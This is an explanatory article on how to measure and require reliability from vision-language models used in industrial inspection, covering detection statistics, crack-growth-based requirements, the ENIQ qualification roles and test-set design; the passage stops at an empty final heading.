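# Reliability standards for vision-language models in industrial inspection

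## What inspection reliability means and how vision-language models are used

Industrial inspection is the examination of equipment, structures and products for flaws, such as cracks, dents and corrosion. A flaw beyond the acceptance limit is a defect, and the item must be repaired or rejected before it fails. Inspection reliability is how often an inspection finds flaws of a given kind and size under working conditions, and how often it reports a flaw in sound material. Engineers have measured it for decades in people and instruments. Vision-language models (VLMs), AI models that take images and text and answer in text, now do some of the same work, so the same questions about reliability apply to them.

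### Surfaces and what lies beneath them

In a visual inspection, a person or a camera looks at a surface. Austrian Airlines normally took four to ten hours to check an Airbus this way for structural and paint damage, but a 2019 trial using drones supervised by technicians cut that to less than two (Ryan, 2026, *Autonomous Aircraft Inspection Test Planned At Warner Robins*). At the Warner Robins depot in Georgia, US Air Force inspectors also use ultrasonic testing to find structural problems that may not show on the surface. An ultrasonic probe sends high-frequency sound into the metal, and a crack inside reflects part of it back. Ultrasonic testing is a form of nondestructive testing (NDT), which uses instruments to examine a part without harming it. Other forms include X-ray and eddy current testing.

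A model that works from photographs can only detect defects that leave a visible sign. If a crack under a painted wing skin leaves no mark on the paint, the photograph doesn't show it, and further training won't help the model find it. A VLM can be given ultrasonic images instead, but the result then depends on the probe, its calibration and its operator as well as on the model.

Much of the difficulty with bridges is the number of pictures. Highway agencies and their consultants take thousands during biennial and other inspections, and store most of them with little description or inconsistent file names. *Enhance Bridge Image Attribution Through Automated Post Image Processing*, a final report that Upul Attanayake submitted to the Michigan Department of Transportation in 2026, starts from this problem.

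At Delong Steel in Hebei, China, hot-rolled strip moves too fast to inspect by eye, and the company long sold it without a proper surface check. Xie Chuchu (解楚楚, 2026) reports in the Hebei Daily article *AI当“质检员”，带钢告别“摸黑生产”* that six cameras now take about 1,200 images of each coil, and software lists every scratch, crack and peeling patch with its position and size.

### Hits, misses and false calls

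To score these inspections, the tester must first define the inspection opportunity, which is the unit that counts as one try, such as a rivet hole, a weld or an image. The choice affects the score. If a photograph shows three cracks and the system reports one, the result is one success when the unit is the image, but one success and two failures when the unit is the crack. Each opportunity then falls into one of four cells.

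| | Inspection reports a flaw | Inspection reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaw present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No flaw present** | False call | Correct clearance |

Prevalence is the share of opportunities that contain a flaw (the table's upper row). It is usually small in service, which makes a single accuracy figure misleading. Accuracy is the number of hits plus correct clearances, divided by the total number of opportunities. If one opportunity in a hundred contains a flaw, a system that always answers "no flaw" is 99% accurate but detects no flaws.

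Real models show a milder version of the same problem. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, gave seven VLMs 2,021 cropped drone images of power-line parts, 766 of them defective. One of the seven, the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B, had a balanced accuracy of 74.3%, the highest of the group before any training on such images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate on defective items and the clearance rate on sound ones. Behind that figure, the model passed 39.8% of the defective items as normal, raised false calls on 2.1% of the sound ones, and answered "cannot judge" on about 5% of each. (Further training on power-line images brought the misses down to about 5%.)

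Defective items made up 37.9% of that test set. According to Zhang and colleagues, reported defect rates on real production lines are 10 to 100 times lower. If the untrained model inspected 10,000 images with a 1% defect rate, and its error rates stayed the same, it would find about 55 of the 100 defective items, miss 40 and leave 5 unjudged. It would also raise about 205 false alarms, so nearly four in five alarms would be wrong. Its overall accuracy would still rise from about 79% on the test set to about 93%, even though it would be no better at finding defects, because it classifies sound items more accurately and there would be many more of them.

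Published claims for inspection systems often give only a single figure. Xie gives 90% for the Delong Steel system. The Chinese telecoms newspaper 人民邮电报 (2026), in *这家工厂把质检交给云端*, reports that an AI system at an LED-screen factory in Xiamen has reached over 85% accuracy in trials and is still improving. It also says the system completely solves the problem of missed flaws, which the accuracy figure cannot show. Neither article describes its system as a VLM, but the problem has little to do with the type of model.

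Separate counts of misses and false calls still don't show how large the missed flaws were. Two systems can each find 90 of 100 flaws, but one might miss ten faint scratches while the other misses the ten cracks most likely to grow. Engineers therefore use a probability of detection (POD) curve, which plots the chance that an inspection finds a flaw against the flaw's size. The curve usually starts low, because no inspection reliably finds the tiniest flaws, then climbs and flattens out. Someone who knows how large a crack the structure can tolerate can use the curve to see how often the inspection would find a crack of that size.

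The curve also gives people a more precise way to talk about small flaws. Jin Yaopeng, who heads distribution-network inspection at a State Grid unit in Tongliao, told China Daily (2025) that AI can automatically flag even a 2-millimetre crack. That may well be true, but an approver needs to know how many out of a hundred such cracks it would flag on ordinary days and with ordinary photographs.

Methods for answering that question are well established. The standard American guide is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a non-binding handbook better known as MIL-HDBK-1823A. According to *mh1823 Algorithms*, Statistical Engineering's page on the companion software, the handbook covers how to plan a trial, make test specimens and calculate POD curves with 95% confidence bounds. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection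 Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) also covers results recorded only as found or not found. Most VLM answers take this form because of how the models work.

### From an image to a written answer

Software usually shrinks a photograph or cuts it into pieces before a VLM processes it. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (Malikussaid and Gohar, 2026) describes image encoders that reduce every input to 224 or 336 pixels a side. The drone photographs of wind turbine blades in the paper's source dataset measure 5,280 by 2,970 pixels. At 336 by 336, each remaining pixel represents about 139 original ones, and a vertical crack 8 pixels wide shrinks to about half a pixel.

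Older models such as LLaVA-1.5 shrink images to a fixed size in this way. Many newer ones cut the image into tiles. InternVL3.5-8B, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, uses at most twelve tiles of 448 by 448 pixels. This keeps far more detail, but twelve tiles hold about 2.4 million pixels and the turbine photograph has 15.7 million, so the model still loses most of the detail unless someone crops the photograph first.

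An encoder, itself a neural network, then turns each tile into visual tokens. A token is the unit that a language model processes, and a visual token is a list of numbers that summarises one small patch of the image. InternVL3.5-8B uses 256 visual tokens per tile, or one for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. Two models can work from quite different amounts of visual information when given the same file. On the defect-typing images, InternVL3.5-8B used 753 visual tokens per image on average, and Qwen3-VL-8B used 330.

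The prompt is also converted into tokens, which join the visual tokens in a single sequence. Prompts can give the model a lot of guidance. The main prompt in the power-line tests gave the part's name and description, a decision tree for judging it, the question and a list of permitted answers. Because the prompt is part of the input, changing it may change the answer.

The model then writes its answer one text token at a time, where a text token is a word or a piece of one. It uses the whole sequence so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Many systems pick tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, which engineers call sampling. If the model gives "cracked" a probability of 0.4 and "intact" 0.6, the same photograph and prompt will yield "cracked"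 in roughly two runs out of five. Earlier words also affect later ones, so after writing "no visible damage", the model is likely to recommend closing the file.

Operators can reduce this variation by making the software always choose the most probable token, though small numerical differences between servers can still change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable. They can also restrict the output to a fixed format, but an answer in the correct format can still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues did this, every answer was in the correct format, including those from the model that missed 40% of the defects.

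### What a detector does instead

Much automated inspection relies on an older kind of model, the object detector, which takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. In the turbine-blade work, a detector from the widely used YOLO family might return the class "missing teeth on a vortex generator" (a row of small fins on the blade), a score of 91.3% and the four corners of the box. The user sets a threshold, and the software reports only the boxes that score above it, so a threshold of 95% would leave this one out. Lowering the threshold finds more flaws but also produces more false calls, and an engineer can plot this trade-off to choose a threshold.

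A VLM's written answer has no such adjustable setting. The models in the power-line tests returned a token rather than a score, so the tests could not produce a full curve of costs at different settings. Users can extract the probabilities behind the tokens, where the supplier exposes them, or ask the model to state its confidence. But a stated confidence is more generated text, and somebody would have to check it against known flaws before relying on it.

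The turbine-blade detector has only four classes and no label for damage outside them, whereas a VLM can describe damage that nobody listed in advance and add a likely cause and a suggested repair. Some systems combine a detector with a language model. Malikussaid and Gohar, for example, pass the detector's boxes, as text, to a small language model that writes the maintenance report. That language model never receives the image, so a fluent fault report does not show that a VLM examined the photograph.

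### Systems in use at the end of 2026

The clearest commercial example is from the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Its four-legged robot Spot walks through industrial sites and photographs preset locations, and its Orbit software analyses the pictures. On 8 April 2026 the company moved all customers enrolled in its AIVI-Learning service to Google's Gemini models. The tasks include reading gauges and sight glasses, counting pallets, and spotting spills and conveyor-belt damage, and users can see the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The company also updates the models in the cloud with no action by the customer. It presents this as a convenience, but a site may therefore be running a different model from the one it tested.

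An earlier release, Orbit 5.0, introduced what Boston Dynamics' *Spot unlocks more insights about overall site health with new AI-based inspections* calls "pre-programmed vision-language prompts". The answers can be yes or no, a number, a percentage or descriptive text. According to The Robot Report, users can also search past inspections, and a companion feature keeps a visual record of the site in 360-degree images, so an engineer can see how a place looked before a fault.

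In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, the developer's own announcement of the model, Graesser and Xu (2026) report that it reads instruments such as gauges correctly in 86% of cases, and in 93% when it can zoom into the image and run code to work out the needle's position. Zooming avoids some of the detail loss caused by shrinking images. These figures are averages over instruments, and Graesser and Xu don't report how far off the wrong readings were.

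Work on structural damage is at the trial stage. In *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal*, Turkar, Dighe and Dantu (2025) sent a Spot robot into a drainage passage 66 metres long and 1.2 metres across, which is confined, badly lit and dangerous for people. The VLM, GPT-5, marked suspicious regions in a wide view and gave a reason for each, and the robot then moved closer to photograph them. Canal staff agreed with 61.4% of the first proposals and 80% of the final assessments, so the close-ups evidently helped. These figures cover only the regions the model marked, and a crack it missed would not lower them.

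VLMs are also being tested for inspecting electricity networks. *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (2026), a research evaluation rather than a deployment, tests them on a private set of 26,803 images from drone and field inspections. Besides defect detection, it covers severity grading and agents that carry out steps of the maintenance workflow.

Many other AI inspection programmes use conventional vision models or do not specify the type. Attanayake's keywords for the Michigan bridge project include object detection and segmentation, which outlines regions pixel by pixel. The Tongliao platform combines drone pictures with "AI recognition technology" and produces a diagnostic report for maintenance teams, but China Daily does not identify the model. At Warner Robins, the company Exyn planned to demonstrate AI-driven three-dimensional mapping in October 2026 and begin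 operations in January 2027. The depot has also been testing a drone paired with a robot dog to scan aircraft for damage, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Pairs Robot Dogs, Drones For Aircraft Inspections*. Neither account mentions a VLM. An active Indiana Department of Transportation project, *AI-Driven Vision Inspection Analytics to Assist with Quality Control*, aims to have AI verify the documentation that bridge inspectors write, but does not specify the type of model.

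Japan Airlines began a trial in September 2026 with autonomous drones from the French company Donecle. The airline is comparing the drones' images with the results of conventional visual inspections in its hangars, under real maintenance conditions. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Les drones d’inspection de Donecle s’essaient à la flotte de Japan Airlines* (2026) describes the drones and their images without mentioning a VLM.

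## Deciding what must be found and what the model may decide

Before testing a model, a company should decide what the inspection has to find. Otherwise it has nothing to compare the test score with. The requirement depends on how large a flaw the structure can tolerate, how fast the flaw grows and how often someone will inspect the structure.

### How crack growth sets the requirement

A metal aircraft part under repeated load can develop a fatigue crack, which lengthens a little with each flight. Once the crack reaches a critical size, the part can no longer carry the loads it has to withstand. Damage tolerance is the practice of assuming that cracks will occur and making sure that inspectors find them before that point. *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) is guidance on this for large aircraft from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Manufacturers use analysis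 backed by tests to work out how long damage takes to grow from the smallest detectable size to the critical size. Inspections have to fit into that period.

The U.S. Air Force's *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018) requires repeat inspections at or before half the time a crack takes to grow from the detectable size to the critical size. For the detectable size, engineers must use a90/95. To calculate it, they run a trial on known cracks, estimate the crack size that the inspection finds 90% of the time (a90), and take the 95% upper confidence bound on that estimate.

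AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, a page from an online handbook for aircraft engineers, gives an example with a planned interval of 10,000 flight hours for a structure in which a crack must not reach critical size within 20,000. According to the page, the margin covers uncertainties in crack growth that analysis and laboratory tests may not capture.

Suppose that a crack in a flat aluminium skin doubles in length every 5,000 flight hours, and that the skin fails when the crack reaches 4 inches (102 mm). Real cracks follow less tidy rules and often speed up more sharply near the end. For an inspector who moves a pencil-shaped eddy current probe over such a surface by hand, the Air Force assumes an a90/95 of 0.25 inch (6 mm). Growing from 0.25 inch to 4 inches takes four doublings, or 20,000 hours, so inspectors must return at least every 10,000. A less sensitive inspection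 has to happen more often:

| a90/95 | Time to grow to 4 inches | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 inch | 20,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| 0.5 inch | 15,000 hours | 7,500 hours |
| 1 inch | 10,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 2 inches | 5,000 hours | 2,500 hours |

An approver often needs the same calculation in reverse, because the maintenance schedule already fixes the interval. If the interval is *I*, the doubling time *d* and the critical size *c*, then a90/95 must be no larger than *c* × 2^(−2*I*/*d*). With a hangar visit every 5,000 hours, the limit is 4 × 2^(−2), or 1 inch. A VLM that reads photographs would have to meet that limit, whatever its benchmark score. A fairly insensitive inspection can still be acceptable if it is cheap enough to repeat often, which is one attraction of drones. But halving the interval doubles the number of images, and therefore the number of false calls.

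On tightly curved aluminium surfaces, the Air Force assumes an a90 of 0.25 inch but, with the confidence bound, an a90/95 of 0.5 inch. In the example, using the larger figure shortens the interval from 10,000 hours to 7,500. A task group agreed on these figures from capability studies and its members' experience, and anyone who wants to use smaller ones must normally justify them by experiment. The figures also assume clear access and a small inspection area. They don't apply to a model's performance on photographs, so anyone proposing a VLM needs a separate trial.

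The calculation works only for damage that grows slowly and predictably. A dent from a baggage truck, for example, appears at full size. For accidental damage and corrosion, the FAA relies mainly on comparison with past successful practice. It also warns of widespread fatigue damage, in which many small cracks form in similar places and are usually too small at first for normal methods to find reliably. Operators can't rely on inspection alone for this kind of damage, and must sometimes modify or replace the structure.

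### Why a second look may miss the same crack

If one inspection isn't sensitive enough, a planner may hope to compensate by repeating it. If each inspection finds a crack with probability *p*, and misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* inspections finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Three inspections at *p* = 0.7 give 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

Independence means that missing a crack once makes a second miss no more likely, which is seldom true. Suppose that 20 cracks out of 100 lie under dirt and nobody can see them, while each inspection finds 87.5% of the other 80. One inspection still finds 70 of the 100. Three inspections find almost all of the visible 80 and none of the rest, so the total is 80%, and 20 cracks escape instead of 3. The formula errs in this direction whenever some cracks are harder to find than others, because the hard ones make up more of what remains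 after each look. (In mathematical terms, (1 − *p*)^*n* is convex, so its average over easy and hard cracks exceeds its value at the average *p*.)

In the worked example, a crack grows from 0.25 inch long at one inspection to 1 inch at the next, 10,000 hours later. This growth makes it much easier to find, unless the dirt still covers it.

A bridge in Memphis shows how badly the formula can fail. In May 2021 a contractor's inspector found a gaping crack in a steel girder of the Hernando de Soto Bridge, which carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi, and officials closed the bridge for almost three months. The crack had been visible since at least 2016. According to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*, one inspector missed it in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020, and another missed it in 2018. If each inspection independently had a 70% chance of finding the crack, five misses in a row would happen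 about once in 400 times. A shared cause is far more plausible, since the same person kept inspecting the same spans and managers had failed to act properly on colleagues' concerns about his work. The state's report recommended that no inspector examine such a bridge twice in succession.

ARDOT (2021), the state transport department, confirmed that drone video from May 2019 showed evidence of the fracture, but the crew was there to inspect the cables and the upper part of the bridge. A requirement for a VLM should therefore list which parts the model has to check in each photograph.

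Changing the method doesn't always remove the shared cause either. As UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022) recounts, ultrasonic testing in 1982 found a one-inch flaw in the same weld but missed two much larger ones a few inches away. A Tennessee official thinks the testers covered too narrow an area, because a repair in the workshop had made the weld unusually wide. If he is right, the same procedure would have missed the flaws every time. The old test also had a later cost. In 2011, federal highway officials recommended ultrasonic checks on similar welds unless a state had already done them, and this bridge had its 1982 results. (Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, so the interval calculation above would not have fitted this crack.)

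In *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections*, Jung, Kim and Lee (2023) used eddy current data and found that the benefit of repeating an inspection differed from what full independence predicts. They note that an inspector's earlier results can bias a repeat. An automated system avoids that bias, but its successive readings may barely differ, which also makes them less independent. In *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections Based on Correlated Probability of Detection*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a titanium plate with simulated cracks, accounted for the correlation between inspections in their model, and still recommended repeated inspections.

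The Department of Defense calls it a misconception that repeated inspections improve probability of detection (POD). In its handbook's analogy, five inspectors who agree that one apple is red have learned nothing more about the share of red apples in the barrel. That is right for trials, where scanning ten cracks five times doesn't amount to testing fifty cracks. It is less convincing in service, where a different inspector can find what the last one missed, as eventually happened at Memphis.

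Running the same VLM three times on the same photograph is a particularly weak form of repeat inspection. Random sampling may change the wording, but every run has the same glare in the image and the same gaps in the model's training. A photograph from another angle removes some of these shared causes of error, and an eddy current probe removes more. An approver should give no credit for reruns unless a trial has measured how much they help.

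### What false calls cost

The requirement also needs a limit on false calls, since a model could meet any detection target by reporting a crack in every photograph. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a flaw, a model that detects 90% of flaws finds 90. If it also reports flaws in 20% of the 9,900 images without flaws, it produces 1,980 false reports, and a reviewer finds a real flaw in only about one report in 23.

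The table keeps detection at 90%, changes the false-call rate and allows three minutes to review each report, true or false.

| False calls on sound images | False reports | Share of reports that are true | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,980 | 4% | 104 hours |
| 5% | 495 | 15% | 29 hours |
| 2% | 198 | 31% | 14 hours |

Raising detection to 99% would add only nine true reports, so nearly all the burden comes from images of sound parts. Retesting the positives wouldn't solve the problem, according to Statistical Engineering's *False Positives*, because the results wouldn't be independent. A model that misclassifies a scratch as a crack will probably do so again when retested.

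The images that the model clears are the useful part of the result. At a false-call rate of 20%, the model clears 7,930 images, and ten of them contain flaws. That is one in 793, compared with one in 100 before the inspection. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the flaws in those ten images.

The harm from a false call also depends on what happens after it. If 1% of sound bolt holes draw a false call, and an engine disk has 50 holes, about 40% of sound disks will have at least one, assuming the errors are independent. That rate would be far too high if a single call retired the disk, but tolerable if a technician could resolve the call by wiping the hole with a cloth. The Department of Defense therefore advises counting false calls by hole or by component, depending on the application. If technicians will clean or rework the part to clear a false call, the trial should include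 that step, because it can change how well the inspection detects cracks.

### Four ways to divide the work

A detection size and a false-call limit do not determine who acts on the model's answer. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) writes guidance for nuclear plants, much of which also suits other industries. Its *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), also known as Recommended Practice 13, describes four uses of machine learning and concludes that all of them need qualification, a formal demonstration that the system can meet its requirement.

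| Use | What the person reads | What becomes the model's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second reading | Everything, separately from the model | Formally nothing |
| Support | Everything, with alerts from the model | Formally nothing |
| Partial replacement | Only the areas that the model marks | Every area that it leaves unmarked |
| Full autonomy | Nothing | Finding, locating, identifying and sizing every flaw |

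Full autonomy is the clearest case because the model does all the analysis. With partial replacement, nobody opens the 7,930 cleared images in the example, so nobody finds the ten flaws in them. Qualification must focus on whether the model finds and locates flaws. It must also cover their type and size if the model reports them, since these may influence the person. ENIQ puts some automatic processing in the same group, such as preparing data for a person in ways that human reasoning couldn't manage. Qualification then covers whatever the processing affects.

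In the support role, the person still reads everything and can keep the responsibility, but ENIQ requires qualification because the alerts influence what that person concludes. The case for qualification is hardest to make when the model provides an independent second reading. ENIQ concedes that someone could reasonably think qualification unnecessary there, since a person does the full analysis regardless. It answers that the model's results may sway people even when the two readings are meant to be separate, in which case the model is effectively in the support role.

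A site could weaken this objection by requiring the inspector to sign the reading before seeing the model's answer. But someone still has to settle disagreements, and detection gets worse if the model's "no flaw" persuades an inspector to withdraw a correct call. ENIQ's conclusion seems right for any model whose answer can change a decision, which includes nearly every model worth running.

ENIQ had models trained on labelled inspection data in mind, but a VLM that drafts reports can fit any of the four descriptions, depending on how its drafts are used. If the inspector writes a report first and then compares it with the draft, the VLM provides a second reading. If the reviewer studies every photograph alongside the draft, it provides support. If the reviewer opens only the photographs attached to the draft, the VLM has replaced part of the human reading, and the reviewer relies on a line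 such as "no other damage found" for all the other photographs. If the draft closes a work order without review, the VLM is autonomous.

How reviewers work in practice matters more than the written procedure. If they stop opening photographs that the draft doesn't mention, the model goes from supporting them to partly replacing them, without anyone having approved the change. In the Erie Canal culvert trial, staff judged only the regions that GPT-5 had marked. An operator that inspected this way in service would be relying on the model alone for the rest of the wall.

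A drafted report can also contain claims outside ENIQ's list of analysis tasks, such as how urgent a repair is. An approver should decide separately whether the model may make each kind of claim.

### A sample requirement

The sample below is for a VLM that reads drone photographs of an aircraft's aluminium skin. Reviewers open only the photographs it reports, so this is partial replacement. The crack growth and review times come from the examples above, and a real approver would use figures for their own aircraft and review team.

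| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Check every rivet hole in each photograph and draft a report of any crack |
| Flaws to find | Fatigue cracks at rivet holes that are visible on the surface; eddy current inspection still covers cracks under paint or in inner layers |
| Inspection opportunity | One photograph of one row of rivets; a hit counts only if the draft identifies the right rivet |
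| Crack growth | Length doubles every 5,000 flight hours; critical size is 4 inches (102 mm) |
| Inspection interval | 5,000 flight hours |
| Detection | a90/95 of 1 inch (25 mm) or less |
| Repeated runs | No credit for running the model again on the same photograph |
| False calls | On at most 2% of sound photographs, or about 14 hours of review per 10,000 photographs if 1% contain flaws |
| Photographs the model can't judge | The crew retakes the photograph or an inspector checks the skin; "cannot judge" never counts as clearance |
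| The model may decide | Which photographs the reviewer doesn't need to open |
| An engineer must decide | Whether a reported crack is real, how urgent it is, what repair it needs and whether the aircraft may fly |
| Qualification | Detection and position, plus crack length because the draft states it |
| Version | One frozen version of the model, prompt and settings; after any change, the operator reviews the qualification before further use |

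## Building a test set with known flaws

The sample requirement is an a90/95 of 1 inch or less, with false calls on at most 2% of sound photographs. To check a model against it, a tester needs photographs and must know which rivet holes in them have cracks, how long each crack is, and which photographs show no cracks. MIL-HDBK-1823A, the Department of Defense handbook, explains how to design such a trial. The purpose of the trial is to find the largest crack the inspection can miss, not the smallest crack it can find.

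### How many flaws, and what sizes

For inspections that record only hits and misses, the handbook recommends at least 60 flawed sites. Inspections that return a signal strength need at least 40, since a measurement carries more information than a yes or no. Both figures count separate flaws rather than photographs. Using 120 hit/miss sites makes the estimate significantly more precise and lowers a90/95. A supplier can therefore improve a90/95 by paying for a larger trial, without changing the model.

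The choice of sizes matters as much as the number. The tester learns little from cracks so long that the model always finds them, or so short that it never does. Suppose detection follows the logistic curve that analysts usually fit to hit/miss data. One crack with a 50% chance of detection then gives as much information about the curve's position as 25 cracks with a 99% chance. According to the handbook, trials tend to contain too many large flaws because small ones are hard to make. A model may therefore score 98% simply because the test was easy. For trials on ultrasonic images, the handbook recommends choosing flaws so that the system misses about a third of them.

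In the 1980s, engineers spaced flaw sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives many small flaws and few large ones. The handbook now recommends even spacing on a linear scale because this puts more flaws near a90. With 120 cracks between 0.1 and 1.3 inches, logarithmic spacing would put about 29 above 0.7 inch, while linear spacing would put 60 there, around the 1-inch limit the approver cares about. The tester can locate the uncertain range beforehand by running the model on a few cracks that won't count towards the score.

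### Why sound sites should outnumber flawed ones

The handbook recommends at least three sound sites for every flawed one, and sets a minimum of one for one. The sound sites are used to estimate the false-call rate. A trial needs at least 100 of them to show a rate below 1%, and at least 1,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. Even these numbers are modest, since a model with a true false-call rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of making no false calls on 100 sound sites.

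For the sample requirement, three sound photographs for each cracked one is too few, because 120 cracked photographs would be matched with only 360 sound ones. An approver who wants 95% confidence that the false-call rate is below 2% could then accept no more than two false calls, and a model with a true rate of 1% would fail about seven times in ten. With 1,000 sound photographs, the approver could accept 12 false calls, and the same model would pass about four times in five. Sound photographs cost far less than photographs of cracks, so adding more of them is an inexpensive way to reduce the chance of rejecting a good model.

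The sites must also be independent, meaning that knowledge of one site doesn't affect the result at another. Overlapping drone photographs of the same rivets fail this condition. A thousand photographs of a single aircraft nearly fail it too, because they have the same paint, dirt and lighting. The tester should list the sound sites before the trial starts, so that no one can dismiss a false call afterwards by deciding it fell outside the test area.

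### Establishing the truth

In a laboratory, technicians can measure a surface crack under a microscope at about 40 times magnification, with enough load on the specimen to hold the crack open. The handbook specifies measuring the final length to within 0.001 inch (0.025 mm). Technicians also break open some specimens to check crack depth and cut through others to check buried flaws.

Even if errors in the recorded sizes average out to zero, they make detection seem to depend less on size than it does, so the fitted curve is too shallow. This is a particular risk when someone estimates crack lengths from photographs taken at an angle.

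The tester can't cut up an aircraft that has to fly again, so they need a more sensitive inspection method to find out where the cracks are. For the sample requirement, a technician could run an eddy current probe around every rivet hole shown in the photographs. This adds little cost if the tester takes the photographs just before a scheduled eddy current inspection. The probe will miss some very short cracks, so the tester will wrongly label a few photographs as sound, but the probe should rarely miss cracks near the 1-inch limit.

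Eddy current testing also finds cracks that leave no mark on the surface, which the sample requirement excludes. Someone must therefore decide which cracks are visible, and they should do so by examining the skin with a magnifier. If they decide from the drone photograph, they'll tend to exclude the faint cracks that are most important to the trial.

People usually label image collections by drawing around each flaw on a screen. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a dataset of damage to civil structures, annotators first labelled a pilot of 10 to 50 images for each new kind of image. The pilot exposed gaps in the instructions before the annotators went on to batches of 500 to 1,000. A second team then reviewed a 10% sample, flaw by flaw. Such a review catches labelling mistakes, but not cracks that neither team could make out in the image.

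### Flaws that everyone missed

Many inspection photographs exist only because an inspector had already found something. *dacl10k* (2023), a collection of bridge damage images, describes how inspectors in Germany detect a defect, then photograph it and note its type, size and location. If they miss a crack, they don't photograph it. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) chose the 239 steel-bridge images in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* because inspectors' marks showed the crack length, so the same limit applies.

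Suppose a group of bridges has 100 cracks and inspectors found 70 of them. A model detects 63 of those 70, so its score is 90%. If it would detect only nine of the 30 cracks the inspectors missed, its true detection rate is 72%. A score measured this way will usually be too high, because cracks that are hard for people to see are often hard for a model too. If photographs of the missed cracks are labeled as showing no cracks, the test also counts the model's nine correct detections as false calls.

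To avoid both errors, the tester should choose the panels before anyone inspects them, apply the more sensitive method to all of them, and keep every crack it finds. Retired aircraft are useful for this because technicians can take the skin apart.

### Real, manufactured, simulated and inserted flaws

Few operators have 120 suitable cracks from service, so most trials need flaws from other sources.

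| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws from service | Natural shape, dirt and wear | Scarce, and the tester can't choose the sizes |
| Manufactured flaws | Known size and position | May look cleaner or more regular than real ones |
| Fully simulated images | Any number of sizes, angles and lighting conditions | Everything depends on the realism of the simulation |
| Flaws inserted digitally into real images | Real backgrounds at low cost | Editing traces, and often very few original flaws |

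The handbook's ideal is service hardware with measurable flaws, and the next best is a specimen with a fatigue crack grown in it. Technicians cut a small starter notch, load the specimen for roughly 10,000 to 50,000 cycles until a crack grows from the notch, and then machine the notch away. A notch alone is enough to check that a scan covers the right area, but not to measure how a system responds to real fatigue cracks. A notch would probably be too easy to spot in a photograph, since it is wider and straighter than a crack. For a VLM trial, the specimens also need paint, rivets and grime like those on the aircraft.

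Simulation gives the tester far more control. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) generated 105 X-ray weld cracks at random positions, with sizes centred on the detection limit, in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*. *CERBERUS* (2025) provides simulated crack inspections of walls and culverts, and adds film posters and graffiti to test whether a model mistakes them for damage. Simulations like these can help find weaknesses early, but an image from a game engine may lack the clutter that causes errors on a real wall.

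The best-known early example of digital insertion comes from ultrasonic testing. In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) scanned a stainless-steel pipe weld with three manufactured cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. Their software extracted the three crack signals, weakened them to imitate smaller cracks, and inserted them at different places in the scan, producing 20,000 variations for training a neural network. It also copied signals from crack-free weld to other places in the scan, so that the network couldn't score well just by recognising traces of editing.

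The network and three experienced inspectors then examined the same 200 new images, 86 of which contained cracks. The network found all 86 and made no false calls. The inspectors had a90/95 values of 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm, with 917, 36 and 2 false calls respectively.

This was an early sign that a network could outperform people on a difficult inspection task, but the trial provides little information about the network's limits. Because the network missed nothing, Virkkunen and colleagues had to add 30 artificial misses at size zero to fit a curve, and the 0.9 mm they report for the network is the size of the smallest crack in the test. The test images were new, but they came from the same three cracks as the training images, so by the handbook's logic the trial had three flaws rather than 86. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge that three cracks can't capture natural variation, and cite an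 ASTM standard that requires 30.

Newer image generators make it easier to mistake many images of a few defects for a varied test set. *Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality Inspection* (2026) describes how to make 150 defect images from four real samples. That may be a sensible way to train a detector for a new product, but a test set made this way would still represent only four defects.

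The realism of synthetic defects is hard to judge, because defects that work well on a public benchmark can work less well on worn industrial parts. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) made synthetic defects by blending textures into irregular patches on photographs of reusable containers. They trained a classifier on images of undamaged containers and these synthetic defects, then tested it on real damage, where it reached an AUROC of 0.70. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random defective image higher than a random undamaged one, so 0.5 is guesswork. Training with 10% of the real defects raised the result to 0.88. On the textures in MVTec AD, a popular public benchmark, synthetic defects did as well as real ones, at 0.995 against 0.994.

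Kühn (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *SynSur*, using defects generated by a diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators. Synthetic images alone did not replace real data, but they helped a good deal when real images were scarce. These results are about training, but they also matter for testing. If synthetic cracks differ from real ones in ways a model can detect, a test on synthetic cracks measures the wrong skill. It is safer to train on synthetic defects and test only on real production-line images, as in *Synthetic data generation framework for quality control automation in gravure printing* (2026).

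ENIQ permits simulated and augmented training data but expects the applicant to declare and justify it. An approver should apply at least the same rule to test images. A few inserted cracks can help explore how performance changes with crack size, as long as the report gives their results separately.

### Keeping the answers out of the test

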